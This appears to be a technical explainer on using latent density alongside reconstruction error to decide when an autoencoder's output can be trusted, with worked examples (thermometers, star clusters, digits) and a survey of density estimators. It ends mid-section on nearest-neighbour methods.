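# Using density estimates to decide when a generative model's reconstruction can be trusted

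## What the check does and the terms it needs

An autoencoder is a neural network that reduces an input, such as an image or a set of measurements, to a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. Engineers use autoencoders to compress data, to give other programs a compact description of their inputs, and to spot unusual inputs. An autoencoder learns from a training set, and its training doesn't guarantee that it will work well on inputs unlike those in the set. An autoencoder trained on chest X-rays will still return an image when given a photograph of a dog, and that image may look much like a chest X-ray.

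One safeguard is to estimate the density of the training data near a new input and withhold the reconstruction if the density is low. The model was trained on few examples near such an input, so its output is largely extrapolation.

The idea predates modern autoencoders. In 1992, *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* used density estimates to reject faults that were absent from a classifier's training data. Two years later, in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Christopher Bishop proposed using the density of a neural network's inputs to validate its outputs, and tried the method on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) report in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a density model he fitted to four classes of data picked out examples of a fifth, though they suspect this worked partly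 because only 16 numbers described each example.

### One input, from start to finish

Géron, Laroche and colleagues (2026) ran the whole procedure on real data in *Unresolved Binary Systems in the Rubin Era I*. They looked for binary stars, pairs so close together that a telescope records a single point of light, in 47 Tucanae, a dense cluster of old stars. The observations, from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, had no labels, so they trained their autoencoder on 40,000 simulated stars and pairs. They then had to work out which real stars resembled the simulations closely enough.

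The network takes six numbers for each star: its brightness through one filter, two colours (differences in brightness between filters) and the measurement uncertainty of each of these three values. One half of the network, the encoder, compresses the six numbers into four, called the star's latent code. Each code is a point in the four-dimensional latent space, which contains all possible codes. The other half, the decoder, reconstructs the brightness and the two colours from the code.

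For each real star, Géron and colleagues then compute the average distance from its code to the ten nearest codes of simulated stars. A long distance means that few training codes lie nearby, so the latent density is low. This is one of several ways to estimate that density. They also record how badly the decoder rebuilt the star. For each of the two scores, they set a threshold, or cut-off, at the value that 97% of the simulated stars stay below. They remove any real star that is above either threshold. This removed about 5% of the real stars and left 1,424 of 1,499.

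These astronomers wanted to release a classification, single star or pair, which another small network computes from the same four-number code. If the code is far from every training code, there is little support for either the rebuilt colours or the label. The scores don't show why a star was rejected, however. Géron and colleagues point out that it might be a stray from outside the cluster, a member of a type that the simulations left out, or something new. Measurement noise can also matter, because the encoder receives the uncertainties too and gives two stars of identical colour different codes if one of the measurements was noisier.

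Systems differ in what they do with a rejected input. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes how an alarm in a reinforcement-learning system, where a program learns to control a machine by trial and error, might hand control to a simpler and safer controller. Jordan and Bishop's *Neural Networks* (1996) cites a density model of normal mammograms that marked unusual regions for a clinician to examine. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) distinguishes rejection for novelty from an older kind, "ambiguity" rejection, for inputs that fall between two familiar classes. The star study needed both. After the density check, Géron and colleagues counted a star as a pair only if the classifier's score exceeded 0.9, and 32 stars passed.

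### Reconstruction error and density

Reconstruction error is the distance between an input and its rebuilt version, usually the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. If *x* is the input, *e* the encoder and *g* the decoder, the error is ‖*x* − *g*(*e*(*x*))‖². An input of (2, 5, 1) that comes back as (2, 4, 1) has an error of 1. Some error is normal, because the code is usually much shorter than the input. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025, *Machine Learning*) note that an autoencoder with a large enough code and flexible enough networks could copy every input.

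A probability density gives a probability only when it is added up over a region. Suppose that adult heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The density at the average height is then about 0.04 per centimetre, and the probability that someone falls within half a centimetre of the average is about 4%. In metres, the same density is 4 per metre, which is too large to be a probability, but the probability of falling within that range is still 4%. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) make the same point about neural networks in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, explaining that the density a model assigns to an image is not the probability of that image.

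Measuring a length in metres instead of centimetres multiplies every density by 100 and keeps their order. Stretching the scale unevenly can reverse the order of two points' densities, as *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) illustrates. Whether an input has low density therefore depends on the space in which density is measured. An image can lie in a dense region of pixel space but a sparse region of latent space, or the reverse.

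Densities over many numbers are also very small. The standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, has a peak density of about 10⁻⁴⁰ when extended to 100 independent numbers. Software instead works with the natural logarithm of the density, called the log density, which is about −92 here. It is easier to handle and keeps the ranking intact. Many papers call it the log-likelihood when it refers to an input under a model.

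A sparse region is a part of latent space that holds few or no training codes. A sparse code is one with few non-zero entries, such as (0, 0, 3.1, 0, 0, 0.4), and a sparse autoencoder is trained to favour such codes. The two meanings of "sparse" are unrelated, so a sparse code can lie in a dense region if many training inputs have similar codes.

### False alarms and AUROC

The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that the check rejects. If it rejects 30 of 1,000 normal inputs, the rate is 3%. For the stars, each threshold is set to exclude 3% of the simulated stars, which are normal by definition, so the two thresholds together exclude between 3% and 6% of them. A real sample with no anomalies could therefore easily have lost 5%. Géron and colleagues report some real stars that score worse than the simulated ones on both counts, and those probably are anomalies, but the size of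 the loss is not evidence for or against anomalies in the sample.

A stricter threshold catches more anomalies but also rejects more normal inputs. To compare two scoring methods without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two anomalies score 3 and 5, the anomaly has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

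The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so taking logarithms doesn't change it. The choice of anomalies can change it a lot. Järve and colleagues fitted a density model to the features that an image classifier computes. The AUROC was 0.869 when photographs from a set with ten categories were the normal data and a set with a hundred categories supplied the anomalies, and 0.731 when the two sets were swapped. Computing the AUROC also requires known anomalies, which the star study did not have.

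AUROC measures how well the check separates normal inputs from anomalies, regardless of how well the autoencoder reconstructs them. Rejecting an anomaly counts as a success even if the autoencoder reconstructed it perfectly, and rejecting a normal input counts as a false alarm even if the reconstruction was bad.

### The variational autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder gives each input one fixed code. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder instead outputs a mean and a spread, and the program draws the code at random from the bell curve they describe, so encoding the same X-ray twice gives slightly different codes. Training also pulls the codes towards a simple distribution fixed in advance, called the prior, which is usually a standard Gaussian. This is done so that decoding a random code drawn from the prior will, ideally, produce something that looks like the training data.

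The prior is a poor choice of density for the check, even though its formula is known exactly, because training only encourages the codes to follow it. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (Kalinin, 2026) shows that codes can have the mean and variance of the prior and still form separate clusters with few codes between them. For example, if each code is a single number, half the training codes could cluster around −0.95 and half around +0.95, each cluster with a standard deviation of 0.32. Overall, the codes would have mean 0 and variance about 1, like the prior. At zero, the prior is at its peak, with a density of 0.40, but the training codes have a density of about 0.015, roughly 26 times lower. A check that used the prior would therefore rate a code at zero as the most typical possible and accept it.

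A variational autoencoder also assigns a density to the input itself, averaged over all the codes that might have produced it. One version of the check applies its threshold to this density, called the marginal likelihood, instead of to the latent density. Nobody can compute the average exactly for a realistic network, so the software computes a lower bound.

### What "unusable" can mean

The check rejects inputs to avoid releasing unusable reconstructions, but people use "unusable" for largely unrelated problems.

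The most obvious problem a density check can miss is an unfaithful reconstruction, an output that differs from the input in ways that matter to its user. Suppose that a hospital stores X-rays as latent codes and the decoder smooths away a small nodule. If the X-ray is an ordinary chest film, its code lies among thousands of training codes and has high latent density. Reconstruction error may be no better a guide. In an image of a million pixels, losing a nodule that covered 400 pixels and differed from its surroundings by 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the summed squared error, while harmless noise of 0.01 in every pixel adds 100.

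An invalid output breaks the rules of its domain, as when a decoder for molecules returns a carbon atom with five bonds. One extra bond changes little in the numbers that describe a molecule, so the reconstruction error can be small, but a program that counts bonds will catch the fault. The same program will pass a valid molecule that is the wrong one. Density differs from both reconstruction error and validity. In his analysis of handwritten digits, Kalinin observes that a code can be probable under the prior, lie where training codes are scarce, and still decode to an image that an independent classifier labels with confidence. A confident label also doesn't establish that the decoded object could physically exist. Chemists who search latent space for new molecules start from a code and have no input to compare the output with, so reconstruction error is undefined and they have only density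 and the rules of chemistry to rely on.

In the remaining case, the output is close to the input, but the input is unlike anything on which the system's builders tested it. This happens because training lowers the error on the training data and, as *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) notes, puts no constraint on it elsewhere. Suppose the 47 Tucanae network receives a type of star that the simulations left out and rebuilds its colours accurately. The low reconstruction error would give no warning, but the latent density might, provided that the encoder places the star away from the training codes. That warning would help someone who needed to know whether the star was a pair, because no test supports the network's label for it, but it would lead someone who needed only the colours to discard a good reconstruction.

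## Why a small reconstruction error does not show that an input is normal

Many anomaly detectors use reconstruction error alone, so they would classify that unfamiliar star as normal. They rely on the assumption that a network trained only on normal data will reconstruct normal inputs accurately and anomalies badly, so that a high error indicates an anomaly and a low error indicates a normal input.

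*Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (Cai, Chen and Cheng, 2024) describes how an autoencoder trained on healthy scans would ideally remove the lesion from a scan, so that subtracting the output from the input leaves only the lesion. But training doesn't constrain the error on unfamiliar inputs, so the network may copy the lesion as well.

### Two thermometers and four readings

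Suppose two thermometers sit side by side on a pipe, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are their readings relative to the pipe's usual temperature. The thermometers normally agree, so the training data lie near the line *x*₂ = *x*₁. An autoencoder can describe each pair of readings with one number, its position along the line. The encoder computes *z* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2, and the decoder returns (*z*/√2, *z*/√2), the point on the line nearest the input. Both outputs equal the average of the two readings, so the squared error is (*x*₁ − *x*₂)²/2.

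Suppose also that the training codes follow a standard normal distribution, so the log latent density at *z* is −0.92 − *z*²/2. If the data scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average squared error on normal data is 0.01.

The model reconstructs the reading (0.5, 0.6) as (0.55, 0.55), with an error of 0.005. The reading's code is 0.78, with a log density of −1.2, so both the error and the density are ordinary.

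At a reading of (10, 10), the thermometers agree but the pipe is dangerously hot. The model reconstructs this reading exactly, so the error is zero, lower than for almost any normal reading. However, the code is 14.1, which is 14 standard deviations from the centre, and the log density is −100.9.

A reading of (2, −2) has a code of 0, where the log of the latent density peaks at −0.9. The decoder returns (0, 0), which represents a pipe at its usual temperature. The error of 8 is 800 times the average for normal readings, so at least one thermometer is probably broken.

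Finally, the model reconstructs (10, −4) as (3, 3), with an error of 98. The input's code is 4.2, and the code's log density is −9.9. About one normal code in 45,000 lies at least that far from zero.

| | High latent density | Low latent density |
|---|---|---|
| **Low error** | (0.5, 0.6): error 0.005, log density −1.2. The input resembles the training data, and the user can rely on the output. | (10, 10): error 0, log density −100.9. The output is an exact copy of an input unlike any in training. It is safe to use as a copy, but nobody has tested anything else computed from the code. |
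| **High error** | (2, −2): error 8, log density −0.9. The code is typical, but it fits a different input, so the output is wrong. | (10, −4): error 98, log density −9.9. Either score is enough to reject the input. |

Reconstruction error measures an input's distance from the line, and latent density measures how unusual its position along the line is, so neither can replace the other. An operator who checked only the error would miss the overheating pipe, and one who checked only the density would miss the broken thermometer and accept a wrong reconstruction.

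### The proof for linear models

The hot pipe example illustrates a general result. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the flat surface of a chosen dimension *d* that lies closest to the data, and replaces each point with the nearest point on that surface. Let *x* be an input minus the mean of the data, written as a row of *n* numbers, and let *V* be a matrix whose *d* columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the surface. The code is *xV* and the reconstruction is *xVV*ᵀ.

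For any list *c* of *d* numbers, the input *a* = *c**V*ᵀ has zero reconstruction error. The columns of *V* are perpendicular and have length 1, so *V*ᵀ*V* is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged, so the reconstruction of *a* is *c**V*ᵀ*VV*ᵀ = *c**V*ᵀ = *a*. The input *a* also has the same Euclidean length as *c*. If *c* is longer than the longest training example by some margin, *a* is at least that far from every training example. In the pipe example, *V* is the single column (1/√2, 1/√2), and *c* = 14.14 gives approximately (10, 10).

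A linear autoencoder, whose layers only multiply and add, ends up with the same surface. When its training error is as low as possible, its encoder is *VC* and its decoder is *C*⁻¹*V*ᵀ for some invertible matrix *C*, so *C* and *C*⁻¹ cancel and leave *VV*ᵀ. Extra linear layers change nothing, because multiplying by several matrices is the same as multiplying by their product. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) gives a version of this argument that builds on a 1988 analysis by Bourlard and Kamp.

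The result is less of a problem for anomalies that have nothing in common with the data. When an input is displaced in a random direction, on average a fraction 1 − *d*/*n* of the displacement's squared length remains as reconstruction error, which is 99.7% for a 784-pixel image and a two-number code. Anomalies that exaggerate a pattern in the normal data, as the overheating pipe does, are the main concern.

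### Beyond the edge of the data

Practical autoencoders put non-linear functions between their layers so that they can follow curved data. The most common is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Along any straight path away from the data, there is a point beyond which no ReLU unit switches between these two states. The network is linear from there on, and it may reconstruct distant points as well as a linear autoencoder does. For data lying exactly on the line *x*₂ = *x*₁, Bouman and Heskes show that a simple ReLU autoencoder can reach zero training error with the same weights as the linear one, and with those weights it also reconstructs (10, 10) perfectly.

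They also trained small autoencoders with one-number codes on three synthetic datasets (a single round cluster, a pair of clusters, and a noisy curve) and mapped the reconstruction error across the plane. With ReLU units and a single cluster, they found an area of near-perfect reconstruction well outside the data, where the error was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. In the opposite direction, the encoder and decoder no longer matched exactly, but the error stayed low enough to be a problem. With the curve, these areas were even larger, including when they used a bigger network.

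Sigmoid units behaved better. A sigmoid levels off for very high and very low inputs, so its output cannot keep growing. On the single cluster, the area of low error ended about where the data did. But deep networks of sigmoids are hard to train because the gradient shrinks as it passes back through the layers, so image autoencoders usually combine ReLU units with a sigmoid at the output.

Bouman and Heskes tested a network of that type on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained it on the digits 4, 5 and 7 with a code of only two numbers, which allowed them to search the whole latent space. For each point on a grid of codes, they decoded the code into an image, passed that image through the autoencoder and measured the error. Near (−4.2, −5.2), away from the training codes, they found an image that shared some strokes with the training digits but was not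 a digit. Its error was 0.014. The best-rebuilt normal image had an error of 8.47, about 600 times higher. (These figures must be totals over all the pixels, since the mean squared difference between values from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1.)

Two features of the test widen the gap in reconstruction error between the non-digit and the real digits. The model encodes each image as two numbers, too few to describe handwriting accurately, so even the best-reconstructed real digit had a large error. The decoder had also generated the non-digit, so at least one code was certain to reproduce it, whereas most images have no such code. The test proves that anomalies can be reconstructed well, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real anomalies.

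In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt the model of digits 4, 5 and 7 and used the other seven digits as anomalies. Reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.866, so it is informative on this task, although it performs very unevenly across the anomalous digits.

### Between clusters

A network can reconstruct an anomaly with low error by extrapolating past the edge of the data or by interpolating between groups of normal data. Sigmoid units do not prevent interpolation. With two clusters of normal data, Bouman and Heskes found that ReLU networks had an area of good reconstruction in the gap between the clusters. Sigmoid networks had a strip of low error where the units used for one cluster overlapped with those used for the other. No point on the strip had a lower error than all the normal data, but much of the strip had a lower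 error than many normal points.

The same thing happened with images. After the network was trained on the digits 0 and 1, a tiny region between the two groups of codes decoded to a mixture of a 0 and a 1. The mixture's reconstruction error was 0.022, against 1.61 for the real digit with the lowest error. At the outer edge of the 1s, where training codes were also scarce, another region of low error decoded to a 1 with an unusual slant. This is a legitimate digit that a user would probably want to accept. Low error in a sparse region can therefore mean that the network has generalised correctly.

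Yamaç and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, which they call "join blindness". Suppose each input consists of three numbers, and normal inputs have the form (*s*, 0, 0) or (0, *t*, 0), so that each kind lies on its own line. A linear network that reconstructs both kinds must also reconstruct every sum of the two, so it reconstructs (3, 3, 0) perfectly even though that point is on neither line. A non-linear network could in principle reconstruct only points on the two lines, but nothing in ordinary training makes it do so. Yamaç and colleagues also treat extrapolation as a result of a network reconstructing too much. Their geometric explanation fits extrapolation less well, since a line has no ends and (100, 0, 0) counts as normal.

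Experiments on handwritten digits give some support to the explanation. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, trained autoencoders on nine of the ten digits and tested whether reconstruction error picked out the tenth. When the missing digit was 1, the AUROC was 0.131, far below chance, so the network usually rebuilt a 1 better than the digits it had trained on. Detection was also poor when the missing digit was 7 or 9. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the network can assemble these shapes from parts of other digits. For example, a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9.

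Data from machinery also has gaps of this kind, because machines often have several normal operating regimes. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) examines faults in industrial systems that either fall between two regimes or break the usual correlation between sensors. On one dataset, reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.490 for these faults, no better than guessing, while a score based on latent density reached 0.663.

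Shortening the code to close the gaps can cause the opposite failure. Yamaç and colleagues argue that a network with too little capacity may keep the features that all the normal groups share and drop the ones that distinguish them. It then reconstructs normal inputs poorly, which causes false alarms.

### Inputs simpler than the training data

Some anomalies have a low error because they contain little to reconstruct. Yoon and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on images of a single uniform shade. The AUROC for reconstruction error was 0.006, so nearly every blank image had a lower error than nearly every photograph. For photographs of house numbers, which have less detail than the training images, the AUROC was 0.175.

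Blurring has a similar effect. Yamaç and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on sharp photographs and found that it rebuilt strongly blurred ones much better than sharp ones. Reconstruction quality rose from 27.6 decibels on sharp photographs to 37.0 on blurred ones, roughly a ninefold drop in squared error. The model kept broad shapes but lost fine detail, and a blurred photograph has little fine detail to lose. Anyone using high reconstruction error to identify damaged photographs would therefore have discarded the sharp ones. A plain autoencoder rebuilt sharp and blurred images almost equally well, so its reconstruction error did not help distinguish them either.

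### Failures that come and go

Bouman and Heskes did not find these regions in every network. Whether they could easily find one depended on which digits they chose as normal and on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. In some runs, a region of low error disappeared after one epoch (a pass through the training data) and returned after the next. Two networks with the same design and training data could therefore miss different anomalies.

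This is hard to guard against, because the usual measure of training progress uses only normal data. Testing on known anomalies isn't enough, since a network can detect one kind and miss another. Bouman and Heskes recommend at least searching for failures deliberately, as they did with their grid. For codes of more than a few numbers, where a grid is impractical, they suggest an optimisation method that moves step by step towards codes whose decoded images have low error. Even if such a search finds no failures, the network may still be unsafe.

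They also doubt that latent density would solve the problem, and conclude from their experiments that it does not always work in practice. An anomaly can land where the codes of two normal classes meet, and the density there may be high. However, they did not measure how often a density check would have caught the images they constructed. The non-digit near (−4.2, −5.2) came from a region with few training codes, so the check might have helped in that case.

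### The identity shortcut

A network may also reconstruct anomalies with low error because it has learned to copy its input. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022) calls this the "identical shortcut" and describes it as a particular danger when one network has to reconstruct many kinds of object. A network that returned every input unchanged would have a perfect training score but would never detect an anomaly.

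Cai and colleagues reject this explanation for autoencoders with short codes. Let *D* be the number of values that enter the layer that produces the code, and *d* the length of the code. To copy every input, the weight matrices on either side of the code must multiply to give the *D* × *D* identity matrix. This gives *D*² equations in 2*Dd* unknown weights, and they argue that no solution exists if *d* is less than *D*/2. Standard linear algebra shows that no solution exists for any *d* below *D*, because the product has rank at most *d*.

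A short code prevents a network from copying every possible input, but the network may still copy the anomalies a user will meet. Real scans, healthy or diseased, make up a tiny part of all possible inputs, and a short code may have room for both. Cai and colleagues accept this, and attribute the remaining failures to the network's ability to generalise. On one set of chest X-rays, the AUROC was 0.605 with a code of 128 numbers, 0.729 with 4 and 0.665 with 1. On one set of brain scans, the AUROC was highest, at 0.871, with a code of 32 numbers, and fell to 0.366 with 1. All these codes are too short for the network to copy every possible input, so such copying can't explain the differences between them. Cai and colleagues found the best lengths by scoring labelled anomalies, which someone with only healthy scans could not do.

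In *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, Yong and Brintrup (2022) removed the restriction on the code. They tried codes longer than the input and skip connections, which carry information from the encoder to the decoder without passing through the code. Their networks still did not learn the identity function. The best of them had an AUROC of 0.849 in telling CIFAR photographs from house numbers, against 0.696 for the best network with a short code.

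Skip connections account for most of that gain. For a plain autoencoder, lengthening the code alone raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.692, while adding skip connections raised it to 0.816. But when the normal data were pictures of clothing and the anomalies were digits, skip connections lowered a plain autoencoder's AUROC from 0.986 to 0.912.

Autoencoders can sometimes learn to copy their inputs. Yoon and colleagues report that a plain autoencoder with a three-number code for two-number inputs became almost an identity map, but Yong and Brintrup did not see this on two-number data, even with codes of 100 numbers. One possible reason is that Yong and Brintrup's networks ended in sigmoid units, which can only output values from 0 to 1 and so cannot copy distant points.

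Engineers who inspect many types of product with one network still treat the shortcut as a practical problem. *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) tries to prevent it by narrowing the middle of the network and adding noise there. *BoRAD* (2026) defines the shortcut as a near-identity mapping that rebuilds normal and anomalous regions alike, and Cai and colleagues' proof about exact copying does not exclude a near-copy. According to *Capacity-equilibrium reconstruction for multi-class anomaly detection in image-based inspection* (2026), deepening the decoder improves the reconstruction of normal and defective samples together. If the spread of the scores stays the same, the AUROC rises only when the gap between the average errors of normal and defective samples widens. On this account, an exact copy is the extreme case, where the gap is zero. Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as an "identity"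 mapping, since a detector can fail long before its network copies everything.

### Training the error to rise away from the data

In 2021 Yoon and colleagues introduced the normalised autoencoder, whose training penalises low error away from the data. They turn the reconstruction error *l*(*x*) into a probability density:

*p*(*x*) = exp(−*l*(*x*)/*T*) / Ω

Here *T* is a constant that sets the scale of the error, and Ω is the total of the numerator over all possible inputs. Dividing by Ω makes the density add up to 1. Inputs with lower error now have higher density. Because the density must add up to 1, a network that gives low error to inputs far from the data has less density left for the data. Training to make the data as probable as possible therefore discourages low error elsewhere.

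The plain autoencoder for the pipe has no such density because its error is zero along the whole infinite line *x*₂ = *x*₁, which makes Ω infinite. A normalised version can fit the same data by pulling each reconstruction 10% of the way towards the centre, with *T* = 0.02. The reading (10, 10) then comes back as (9, 9), with an error of 2, while (0.5, 0.6) has an error of only 0.011. Dividing 2 by 0.02 gives 100, exactly how far the log latent density at (10, 10) fell below its peak. The error now contains the information that previously required a separate density estimate, but the model reconstructs normal readings slightly less accurately.

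Nobody can compute Ω for a realistic network, but training depends only on how Ω changes with the weights. At each step, the program draws samples from the model's density by starting from an input and repeatedly moving it towards lower error while adding random noise. It then adjusts the weights to lower the error on real data and raise it on these samples. If the network reconstructs an anomaly well, that anomaly should eventually appear among the samples, and training will then raise its error.

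The choice of starting points was critical. When Yoon and colleagues started from the training data, the samples did not travel far enough to find distant regions of low error, and the average AUROC on the missing-digit test was 0.679, about the same as for a plain autoencoder (0.677). They then started from images that the decoder produced, chosen for their low error, which is much the same place where Bouman and Heskes later searched for anomalies. This change raised the average to 0.955, and the AUROC for the digit 1 from 0.131 to 0.919. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.175 to 0.920.

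The method was sensitive to design choices, though. In a shorter run with the digit 9 as the anomaly, the AUROC fell from 0.957 to 0.662 when Yoon and colleagues stopped confining the codes to the surface of a sphere.

*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* describes the same fragility in a harder problem. Physicists at CERN were looking for a hypothetical kind of particle jet, a spray of particles from a collision, in which some of the particles would be invisible dark matter. They trained on simulated jets from ordinary top quarks, each described by eight numbers. A plain autoencoder's AUROC rose early in training, then fell to about 0.5 as the network got better at reconstructing ordinary jets. Shortening the code from six numbers to as few as two made no difference.

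An ordinary normalised autoencoder was unstable on these data, and its errors on both real jets and samples eventually grew without limit. A modified training objective stopped this, but after about 4,000 epochs the region of low error spread beyond the training data. The average errors on real jets and on samples remained equal throughout, so comparing only these averages could not detect the spread.

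The new version instead compares the positions of the jets and the samples using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. If the samples drift away from the real jets, this distance grows even when the reconstruction errors are equal. Training to reduce it was stable, and the detector did as well as or better than every earlier normalised autoencoder across the range of hypothetical jets. The AUROC was highest when the distance was lowest, so the physicists could decide when to stop training without needing any anomalies. The network also no longer needed a short code. It could also do the reverse task, flagging top-quark jets as anomalous after training on dark-matter jets, which a plain autoencoder fails to do.

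Calculating the distance took about 90% of the computing time in training, which can be ten times slower than for an ordinary normalised autoencoder. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate also grows steeply with the number of values in each input, so the method may not work on images even though it worked on inputs of eight values. The physicists suggest an approximation that needs less computation for larger inputs but have not yet tested it.

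Yamaç and colleagues avoid sampling from the model. They disturb a normal input, then train the network to return the clean version and to keep its output a minimum distance from the disturbed input. This distance is larger for a larger disturbance. In the test with the digits 4, 5 and 7, most of the gain came from other changes. Lengthening the code from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893, and the new training raised it only to 0.897. A second autoencoder trained on the codes of the first, together with some further additions, raised it to 0.929.

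The results on damaged photographs were much stronger. Across 16 tests, the average AUROC was 0.504 for a plain autoencoder and 0.941 for the two-stage version. Some of the damage, such as blur, resembled the disturbances used in training, but the detector also did well on rain and underwater images, which did not. The mathematical guarantee is narrower than these results because it covers only the area around the disturbances used in training. On the standard benchmarks, Yamaç and colleagues also used known anomalies to choose which version of the trained network to keep.

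## How density over latent codes is estimated

The pipe example assumed that the training codes follow a standard normal distribution. A real encoder comes with no formula for this distribution, so the latent density has to be estimated. Every method runs the encoder over the training set, fits a density model to the codes, and evaluates that model at the code of each new input. The models differ mainly in the shapes of distribution they can represent, which can determine whether the check accepts an input.

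Suppose each code is a single number. Half the training codes cluster around −3 and half around +3, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.5. A new input has the code 0, which is six standard deviations from both centres, so a useful check should reject it.

### A single Gaussian

The simplest model is one bell curve. It needs the mean *μ* of the training codes and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number in the code varies and how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance *M* measures how far a code *z* lies from the mean, relative to that spread:

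*M*²(*z*) = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

The log density is −½(*M*² + log det Σ + *d* log 2π), where *d* is the length of the code. Only *M*² changes from one code to the next, so ranking codes from smallest to largest distance also ranks them from highest to lowest density. The fit takes one pass through the codes. For codes of 512 numbers, the program stores about 131,000 covariance values, however large the training set.

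In the two-cluster example, the mean is 0 and the variance is 9.25, of which 9 comes from the distance between the clusters. The log density is −2.0 at the new code and −2.5 at the centre of either cluster. The model's density is highest in the empty middle, so a check based on this density would accept the new input more readily than a typical training example.

If the data are labelled, one can partly avoid this problem by fitting a mean for each class, with a shared covariance matrix, and measuring the distance to the nearest mean. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied this method on the features that image classifiers compute just before their output. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, it missed 31.3% of anomalies for one classifier and 58.2% for another, more accurate classifier.

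Müller and Hein traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. If the features of a class were Gaussian, their lengths would vary little in so many dimensions, but in the second classifier they varied widely. Images with short feature vectors received small distances whether or not they were anomalies. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so the check often accepted them. Müller and Hein therefore scale every vector to length 1 before fitting, which improved detection consistently across 44 classifiers.

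Scaling would be a mistake in the pipe example, because the overheating pipe differs from a normal one only in the size of its code, 14.1, and scaling would reduce every positive code to 1.

### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture adds several bell curves together, each with its own weight *w*, mean and covariance:

*p*(*z*) = Σₘ *w*ₘ *N*(*z*; *μ*ₘ, Σₘ)

The usual fitting procedure alternates between dividing each training code among the components, according to how well each component fits it, and recomputing each component from its share of the codes.

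Two components fit the example exactly. The log density is now −0.9 at a cluster centre and −18.2 at 0, so the density is about 33 million times higher at the cluster centre than at 0. This is the opposite of the earlier conclusion, although the codes and the new input are the same.

The modeler has to choose the number of components. With one component, the mixture is the single Gaussian, and with too many, a component can shrink onto a handful of codes. Järve and colleagues chose between 20 and 50 components for image features by testing on held-out data, and fitting took one to eight minutes on a laptop processor. Müller and Hein report that attempts to apply mixtures to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, have so far failed unless the classifier was trained with mixtures in mind.

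The weights cause another problem when some kinds of normal data are rare. If 50% of the training data comes from one operating regime of a machine and 0.1% from another, the log density at the centre of the rare regime is 6.2 lower, even if both clusters are equally tight. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* therefore adds two scores. One is the negative log density under a mixture of 80 components, and the other measures the fit to the closest regime, ignoring the weights. The second score reduces the penalty on valid inputs from rare regimes but does not remove it, because the total still includes the mixture density.

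### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation (KDE) avoids choosing a number of clusters. Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, describes it as a sum of "bumps", one placed on each observation. With *n* training codes *z*ᵢ, the estimate is

*p̂*(*z*) = (1 / *nh*ᵈ) Σᵢ *K*((*z* − *z*ᵢ)/*h*)

where *K* is the shape of the bump, usually a Gaussian, and *h* is its width, called the bandwidth.

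The kernel's bandwidth matters much more than its shape. Silverman drew 200 points from a density with two peaks and plotted estimates with three bandwidths. The narrowest showed detail that the true density lacked, and the widest hid the two peaks. The same can happen with latent codes. Given a large training set, a bandwidth of 0.5 yields a log density of about −9.6 at 0, in the empty middle, and −1.3 at a cluster centre. A bandwidth of 3 yields −2.5 and −2.6, so the middle again appears to be the densest point.

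A fixed bandwidth also works badly in the tails, where there are few observations. Silverman shows this with the lengths of 86 spells of psychiatric treatment. A bandwidth of 20 days gave a noisy tail, while 60 days still left a slight bump there and made the main peak too wide. Errors in the tails are a problem for a rejection check because its threshold normally falls there. Adaptive versions use wider kernels where the data are sparse.

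KDE requires no training beyond choosing a bandwidth, but it must store every training code and compare each new code with all of them. Scoring *n* points against *n* others takes *n*² comparisons. Methods for low dimensions reduce this to about *n* log *n*, according to *Hashing-Based-Estimators for Kernel Density in High Dimensions* (2018). *Latent Anomaly Detection Through Density Matrices* (Gallego-Mejia, Bustos-Brinez and González, 2024) replaces the stored codes with a matrix whose size doesn't depend on *n*, and trains it together with the autoencoder.

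### Nearest neighbours and the local outlier factor

KDE fixes the width of the region and weighs the codes in it. The nearest-neighbour method fixes the number of codes, *k*, and measures how far one must go to find them. If *r* is the distance from *z* to its *k*-th nearest training code, the estimate is

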